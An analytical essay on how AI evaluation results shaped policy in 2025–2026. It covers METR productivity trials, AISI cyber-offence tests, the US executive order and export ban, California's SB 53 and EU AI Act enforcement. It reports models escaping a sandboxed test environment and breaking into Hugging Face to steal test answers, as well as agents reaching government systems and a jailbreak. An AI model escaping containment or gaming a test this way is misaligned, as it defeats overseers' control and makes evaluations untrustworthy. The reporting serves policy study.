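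Almost any trial of affordable size will fail to rule out a moderate effect, so a company that strictly applied a "cannot rule out" rule would keep adding safeguards whatever the trials found. To be useful, the rule has to specify how large an effect matters, and for which users. Anthropic was also applying its own rule to its own evidence, so it could have decided otherwise without breaking any law.

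### A slowdown that people kept citing

The other well-known AI field trial of 2025 shows how long a finding can circulate after the conditions behind it have changed. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers working on their own long-established open-source projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), which covers models available from February to June of that year, reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time.

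METR (2025) worried soon afterwards that people would take the result to mean that AI tools were not useful in general. Its own research showed that models could already complete tasks that took people an hour or two. Sina was still reporting the finding a year later, in a July 2026 Chinese item titled *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("Writing code with AI makes developers 19% less efficient").

By then METR had tried to repeat the trial and concluded that the new data were unreliable. The second experiment began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that the original programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

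METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. In addition, people who ran several AI agents at once could not say how long any one task had taken.

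METR had trouble finding a comparison group because programmers were no longer willing to work without AI. Researchers who studied the later badger culls had similarly run short of unculled land to compare with. An experiment on a popular technology may be possible only for a short time, before most people depend on it.

People have since misreported the follow-up study in both directions. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) describes posts claiming that new research had found an 18% productivity boost, which METR had not concluded. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, says that the follow-up left the estimate for the original group essentially unchanged. That is wrong, because the estimate went from 19% slower to 18% faster. The new estimate's interval included no effect, so METR called the data only very weak evidence of how much had changed.

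METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers, in early 2026. The median respondent said that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question (METR (2026)). METR is wary of these answers because the programmers in its first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who know about that error, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain. METR could inspect the work of two of them, and it was confident that both were exaggerating.

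Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used work records instead of self-reports. The records came from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and the study analysed them using difference-in-differences, the method government scientists used for the later badger culls. Coding became more productive, but the companies' output of finished software rose by less, because people took longer to review code that AI agents had helped to write. A trial that times individual tasks would miss that delay.

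The newest attempt, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, dates from 30 November 2026. Each participant had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids the worst problems of the second trial because everyone had the same task and nobody had to give up AI. But it cannot replace the 19% figure, since nobody worked without AI.

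## Britain and the United States in 2026: model test results and official action

No ministry had commissioned the AI trials of 2025, but in 2026 British and American officials had results from their own agencies, mostly on how well AI models can break into computer networks. British officials published much of what they found but could not compel companies to act on it. American officials published very little, though they had far more power over the companies, most of which are American.

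### AISI tests Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was too dangerous to release publicly, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. The company also started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Governments wanted independent verification. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that AISI could provide this because it had early access to the model and had run the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on equal terms.

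The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete exercises at this level before April 2025. Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack takes dozens of steps, so AISI had also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It could not finish a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office systems it had to get through first.

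With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. That uncertainty matters less than it did in the badger trial, because a single success shows that the model can do the task. The larger doubt is whether the simulation resembles a real company, because AISI's network had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not "say for sure" how the model would do against good defences. The test therefore supported a narrower claim than Anthropic's.

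The official response was to repeat existing security advice, which the test had made more urgent. AISI told organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, and referred them to a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. AISI noted that the scheme helps against common threats whether or not AI is involved.

By May, a newer version of Mythos had completed all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber capabilities of models were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate, capabilities would nearly triple in a year, and at the second they would increase nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend,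 though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

### Official warnings and the evidence for them

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform both hacking and defence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers then issued patches at record rates, but that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. As evidence, officials cited the number of flaws that software makers were finding, including more than a thousand patched in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming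 months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and using cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

These warnings depended little on AISI's tests. AISI had measured what the strongest models could do under instruction in a simulation, while the NCSC was describing ordinary attackers with cheaper tools. The NCSC's November warning would have been justified even if Mythos Preview had failed every test. The April result may have made officials more willing to issue warnings, but the evidence they cited in public came from other sources.

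### The December result

The next AISI result did lead directly to an official statement. AISI had built harder simulations with advice from the NCSC. The hardest was Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models captured the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never captured it. AISI said the results showed a rapid advance in cyber capability since April.

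GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is very probably above 74%. The test conditions matter more than this statistical uncertainty. The accompanying paper, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states in its abstract that the safeguards were off and that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error had given the model a head start. Because of this error, the result may overstate what the model could have done from the intended starting point.

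Press coverage was better than much of the coverage of the badger trial. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) said in its first lines that the safeguards were off. However, the five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes.

On the same day the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less of their systems to the internet and patch them within hours. This link from test to action is about as clear as such links get. The agency that would use the result had helped to design the test, and the Royal Statistical Society thought something similar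 should have happened before the badger trial. But advice is easy for a government to give. In 2003 ministers could stop reactive culling within six days because their own staff were doing it, whereas ministers today have no such control over OpenAI.

### Britain's missing powers

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. California and the European Union have since brought in laws that call for evaluations, but Britain has not, and AISI sees a model only if its developer agrees.

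Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that in October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Four days after that article, the government announced protective measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Soon afterwards it tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith criticises the breadth of these powers, but a law that covered only British companies would miss every model that AISI reported on in 2026.

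On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in Britain's defences, including a lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and a power to stop a company. Even if AISI found that a model was too dangerous to release, nobody in the British government would have a specific power to block the release.

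It is hard to say how much AISI's results contributed to the new clause. The clause is part of a cyber security bill, and AISI is best known for its cyber tests. Yet in its summary the committee justified regulation by citing incidents in which AI agents had escaped test environments and got into government systems. AISI also has reason to be careful about asking for powers itself. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. It could lose access to models if companies came to see it as a future regulator. Legal powers would remove that worry, though they might make companies less open about anything the law did not require them to show.

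### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave three government bodies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks; and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models score above a set threshold and become "covered frontier models".

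Participation is voluntary for developers. Those that take part can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. They can also let the government examine a covered model for any period up to 30 days before they give it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

The threshold is a trigger, like the one Dunnet's review set for badger policy in 1986, but it triggers only a request for access. The order does not specify what officials should do if the examination goes badly, and it says the section must not be read as authority for compulsory licensing. It also concerns only hacking, so a model would not count as "covered" for greatly helping beginners to make a biological virus.

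The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that such a scheme would leave gaps if a major developer declined to join, if officials drew the criteria narrowly, or if the review was too short to find a problem. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds and doesn't specify the benchmark's resources.

The NSA director's part in the scheme has drawn the most specific criticism. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch errors. This is slightly too strong, since the order has three agencies build the benchmark, but the director makes the decision and no outsider reviews it. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory,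 do the assessments while officials with security clearance keep the final say. The centres take no money from AI companies for this work, but they are under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore probably be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

### What prompted the order

| 2026 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public | Company announcement |
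| April | AISI reports that the model can take over a simulated network | Test result |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Official action |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | Company announcement |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models | Official action |
| Summer | Models from four companies reach real systems during security evaluations | Incidents |
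| By early August | The White House completes the testing framework | Official action |
| September | Trump asks companies to police themselves | Official action |

The order and the framework deadline it set both came before the summer's incidents, so the incidents cannot have caused either. They are a much better explanation for Trump's request to companies in September for "tremendous self-policing", which followed reports of AI systems that had escaped their makers' control.

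The two candidate explanations for the order are what Anthropic announced and what the tests showed. The order does not name any test, company or incident. The White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists its aims as stronger cyber security, protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* says concern about the cyber risks of Anthropic's models is understood to have led to the order, but that concern could have come from either the announcement or the tests.

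Sceptics described by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, but its launch did not have the same effect. This suggests that officials were not responding to scores alone. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-5.5 does not appear in AISI's April results and probably came later, and the second model to reach a new level naturally causes less of a stir than the first. American agencies may also have run tests that are still secret. Most likely, Anthropic's announcement got the government's attention, and test results, including AISI's, made the announcement hard to dismiss as marketing.

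### The June ban

Ten days after the order, and three days after Fable 5 became public, the government went much further than the order had described. It told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic responded by turning off both models for all customers (Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (2026)).

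Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the public knows the directive's contents mainly from Anthropic, because the government did not publish it. Anthropic's account suggests that a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, prompted the directive. In a statement quoted in NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*, the company called the jailbreak "narrow", said that every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses, and argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new models.

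That argument is strong if the flaw was as narrow as Anthropic said. But even a narrow flaw can allow more harm in a model that is better at hacking, so officials might reasonably have wanted a stricter standard for this model than for others. Outsiders cannot judge because the finding is not public.

The order said only that its own section on AI models created no licensing power, and the directive relied on other national security authorities, so the two did not strictly conflict. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) still presents the directive as the licensing regime that the order had disclaimed, and the distinction may not have reassured a company deciding whether to volunteer a model. An unnamed legal expert in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* said that companies would have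 little reason to cooperate if they thought the government acted on inaccurate tests.

The ban lasted some weeks. Newsday reported that Fable 5 was then widely available again, while Mythos 5 returned only to US-based organisations that the government had approved. Of the American episodes, this is the one in which a finding about a model led most directly to action, and it has the least public evidence. The halt to reactive culling in 2003 was just as quick, but Defra published the number ministers had acted on, so reviewers could later show that its confidence interval was too narrow.

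### A secret framework and its critics

In early August a White House official said that the testing framework had been finished on time and that talks about next steps had begun (Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In September CBS News reported that the government was withholding the framework from the public.

The order partly explains the secrecy. It describes American AI as something that adversaries want to steal, and it promises to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property. Few companies would lend an unreleased model to an agency that might publish its details. Two other reasons are plausible, though the order does not state them. A published hacking benchmark could show foreign governments which weaknesses worry American officials, and a published threshold would let a developer train a model to score just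 below it.

These are good reasons for hiding the test questions and some of the results, but weaker reasons for hiding the rules, such as the criteria for trusted partners. Liu wants the standards institute NIST to publish those criteria, since access to a covered model is valuable and a company that officials reject currently has no standard to appeal to. AISI has shown that a government can publish a model's success rate and the main limits of a test while withholding sensitive details.

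Secrecy also does not prevent selective citation. An official can announce that a model passed or failed a classified test, and outsiders cannot check what conditions came with the result. In the badger dispute, opponents could look up the part of the result that a minister had left out.

### CAISSI and the White House

The United States already had an agency that tested models and published reports. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department. The order does not mention CAISSI and gives the Commerce Department, through NIST, only a consulting role.

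In June officials told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing and had no permanent head. Its director had been hired and fired within days in April, and his successor had resigned after a few months (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

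The same story, citing two former government officials who would not give their names, says that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report from the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The reports differ in detail, but together they make it likely that control of the centre has moved towards the White House.

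Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry, though none of these reports describes a case in which that happened. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money, both of which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Independent Scientific Group could tell ministers in 2007 that culling was a bad idea because its members did not work for the ministers and were going to publish whatever they found. A centre that answers to the White House and has stopped publishing would find it much harder to give such unwelcome advice.

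### Who tests first

American officials have also asked companies to let US agencies test new models before AISI does. The order already supports this, since its period of up to 30 days comes before a developer releases a covered model to anyone else outside the company. The Americans have a case, because the companies are in their jurisdiction and few governments would want a foreign agency to be first to examine a model that can break into well-defended networks.

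Britain's main loss is time. AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and could report on it within weeks of the announcement. If it has to wait its turn, it may receive later models at about the same time as paying customers, and a warning is less useful once a model is in use.

The June ban also showed how easily AISI could lose all access. Its rule against use by any foreign national would have covered AISI's British staff. When Mythos 5 came back, only approved organisations in the United States could use it, so AISI would have needed a separate arrangement. AISI has the larger budget and still publishes its results, so if its testing were delayed, the public would also learn about new models later.

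## California and the European Union: laws that call for evaluations

At the end of 2026, California and the European Union had binding laws on AI companies, while Britain was still drafting its powers and American federal testing under Executive Order 14409 was voluntary. Both laws require the largest developers to assess their models for dangerous abilities and report what they find, but neither sets a test result that would stop a release. Unlike Californian officials, European officials can make a company withdraw a model.

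### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and would have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The votes were 32 to 1 in the Senate and 48 to 16 in the Assembly, according to Bustamante. Anthropic supported the bill, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*.

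Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill focused on expensive models when small specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He was therefore asking for forecasts rather than proof of past harm, though he did not specify what forecast would be enough. Senator Scott Wiener's office rejected the suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis and said that leading AI experts had helped to write it.

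Newsom announced at the same time that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts would help the state produce the missing analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The research arrived within nine months and Newsom signed a law soon afterwards, so commissioning it did not become a way to put off a decision.

### The expert report

The experts published their findings in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They noted that medical policy often relies on randomised trials, but that the science of testing AI is too immature for that. They would also count simulations, attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with other industries as evidence. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm.

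The experts summed up their advice as "trust but verify". Companies know most about their models, so they should publish their safety practices and test results, and independent evaluators should check both. The experts cited tobacco and oil companies, which had hidden or misrepresented what they knew about the harm their products did.

The report also described what had changed since the veto, relying mostly on companies' own tests. The experts cited Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's view that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats. They found progress in biology especially striking, citing o3's score on the virology test as an example. The null result of Active Site's trial, which began later that month, does not refute their concern, but it shows how quickly persuasive evidence can become debatable.

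### SB 53 and the triggers that companies write

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified it as the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called it a "weaker sequel" to the earlier bill. The legislature cited the experts' report in the law's text, although the experts had taken no position on any bill.

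SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by size, but SB 53 also does this. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

| What a large developer must produce | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, with its thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards it will apply | The public | Reviewed every year |
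| Summaries of its risk assessments for a new model, their results and the part outside evaluators played | The public, with some redactions | By the model's release |
| Summaries of the risks from models it uses internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | The same office, exempt from public records requests | Within 15 days |

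California sets no threshold, but a developer must comply with its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer that ignored its published policy would now be breaking the law, which was not the case when Anthropic applied its own policy in May 2025. This could affect many developers, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that such policies commonly set thresholds at which a company must add safeguards.

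A trigger that a company writes for itself is weak because the law sets no minimum standard for it and the company may change it. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company with a bad test result could apparently raise its threshold, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. For a large company, the embarrassment of doing this may be a stronger deterrent than a $1 million penalty.

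The law also does much less to verify companies' claims than the experts had recommended. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they need not use any. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Late amendments weakened the bill further. They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, made assessments of internal use confidential, and narrowed the definition of some incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

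### The first year of SB 53

The narrower definition mattered within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

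OpenAI described the incident publicly, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the law may not have required it to report anything. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it is unclear whether the models did that. Before the late amendment, the definition would probably have covered the break-in. Arnold and Llerena also argue that officials need reports to learn whether an incident was dangerous, so a law should not require proof of danger before an incident must be reported.

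In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), an assessment of SB 53 by a team led by Scott Singer. *Trust but Verify* calls the law a critical first step and says that risks that were hypothetical when it passed have since been documented. It also concludes that California needs better capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These are large gaps because the law is meant to generate evidence.

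The team knew the law's reasoning well but was not entirely independent, since it was partly assessing its own advice. Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 report, and another contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led that project and has since joined Anthropic. The team also could not yet say much about what officials had learned from the law. The state's first public summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar laws with the same definition of an incident.

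### European duties and powers

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Its strictest rules for them apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those so capable or widely used that their failures could harm people across the Union. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has systemic risk. Under Article 55, companies that provide these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body.

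Article 55 is short, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. A company may sign the code or show that it complies with the article in another way. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), drawn mainly from the code's safety chapter, shows what signing involves. The company runs most of the evaluations itself. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. It sends its full report on each model to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where necessary.

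Signatories also agree not to release a model whose risks exceed the level they have said they will accept. As in California, each company sets that level. Unlike officials in California, European officials see the full report and can test the model themselves.

Those official powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of substantive enforcement") (高, 2026) lists them. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and, if necessary, require access to it. If its evaluation raises a serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can make the company add safeguards. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million at the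 3% rate, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

The Act allows the Commission to act on a bad result but does not require it to, so much depends on whether the Commission has the staff and the will. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to be more active.

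On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned the power to recall them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined a company or restricted a model.

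### How much evidence to wait for

Newsom's demand for evidence is part of a wider dispute. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that requiring a high standard of proof can prevent governments from ever getting that proof. Companies hold much of the evidence about AI and choose what to release. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat system threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

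Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a model, from process rules, which govern how the developer works, for example by requiring it to register models, document tests or report incidents. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules now. They list fifteen such measures. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

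Casper and colleagues also compare calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' calls for more research. They criticise a 2024 article by Bommasani and others because five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to industry. The authors should have disclosed those ties. Tobacco companies misused an argument for waiting, but that does not make every such argument wrong.

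By 2025 the two sides were closer than this exchange suggests. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues supported rules that generate evidence, such as incident reporting and protection for outside researchers. They quoted the international scientific report on AI safety on the dilemma that early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting may leave society unprepared. They also wanted policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Active Site's trial tested for this kind of risk. The remaining disagreement is mainly about rules that restrict models.

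There is a good case for waiting before imposing such restrictions, even if AI could be harmful. A government that acts on a mistaken theory can do harm and struggle to notice. British officials may have done this for two decades by killing badgers around infected farms.

SB 1047 might also have become outdated quickly. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power. Other developers were improving their models by using more computing power when the models answered questions, as well as in training. Bommasani and colleagues describe both changes. A rule based on training cost would have started to miss capable models almost at once. Restrictions can also deprive people of useful products, and a badly drafted law is hard to repeal once companies and regulators have organised their work around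 it.

The case for waiting is strongest against detailed, permanent restrictions and weaker when the harm would be irreversible. Ministers could stop reactive culling within days, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Waiting is also useful only if someone collects evidence in the meantime, which British officials largely failed to do before the badger trial. A government that postpones restrictions therefore has more reason to require testing and disclosure, and to say what result would change its policy. California has gone part of the way on testing and disclosure, but it has not said what result would change its policy.

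### One test result under two kinds of law

Suppose a company runs an uplift trial before releasing a model. Of 100 beginners with the model, 32 complete a laboratory task that stands in for weapons work, compared with 15 of 100 beginners with only the internet. The model raises the success rate by an estimated factor of 2.1, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.7.

Under a law that only requires disclosure, the company can release the model once it has published the result, and any response is left to journalists, customers and legislators. SB 53 requires slightly more. The company must publish a summary of the result and apply any safeguards its own framework calls for when a model doubles beginners' success. If the framework sets the threshold at a tripling, the company doesn't have to do anything further.

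Suppose the law bars a company from releasing a model that at least doubles beginners' success unless the company adds specified safeguards. The law's wording determines whether this result triggers that requirement.

| The trigger applies if | Does this result set it off? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | Yes | Chance decides cases near the line |
| The trial shows with 95% confidence that the true figure is at least 2 | No | It rewards small trials, which rarely show anything with confidence |
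| The trial cannot rule out a figure of 2 | Yes | Small trials will set it off even when the model has little effect |

The second wording would be very hard to satisfy. If the true figure were 2.1, the company would need roughly 7,200 people in each group to be confident that the figure was above 2, whereas Active Site's whole trial had 153 participants. A legislature might choose this wording because it seemed strict and end up with a law that almost never applied.

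Even so, a trigger has an advantage over disclosure because people have to argue about the threshold and the treatment of uncertainty before they know which side the result will help. King and the Independent Scientific Group argued about whether to count the first year of culling only after both had seen how much the answer mattered. But a fixed threshold can go out of date within months, and legislators may be slow to change it.

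A trigger also gives companies a reason to avoid the test, unless the law requires it and sets a minimum standard. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about reporting. If a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and nobody specifies how thorough the assessment must be, it can reduce its obligations by assessing less.

The EU's law lies between the two. Under the code, the AI Office would receive the full figures and could repeat the trial or test the model in another way. It would then have to decide whether an effect somewhere between 1.2 and 3.7 amounted to a "serious and substantiated concern", the Act's standard for requiring a company to add safeguards. The Act does not set a numerical threshold for that standard.

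## What studies of officials show about the use of evidence

Under the EU's law, a few dozen officials will have to decide what a worrying test result means and whether to act on it. The badger dispute may have been unusual, so it is a poor guide to how officials usually make such decisions. Researchers have studied these decisions more systematically by randomly varying the evidence officials receive, and by following up large sets of trials to see which results governments used.

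### Mayors and a tax letter

In late 2016, newly elected Brazilian mayors met in Brasília for a training convention. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors there and invited them to a 45-minute session on research about tax collection. The other 937 were not invited. An instructor explained that several randomised trials had found that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. The main figure she gave was an increase of about 12%. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned officials in each town to ask whether it sent reminders, without knowing which group the town was in.

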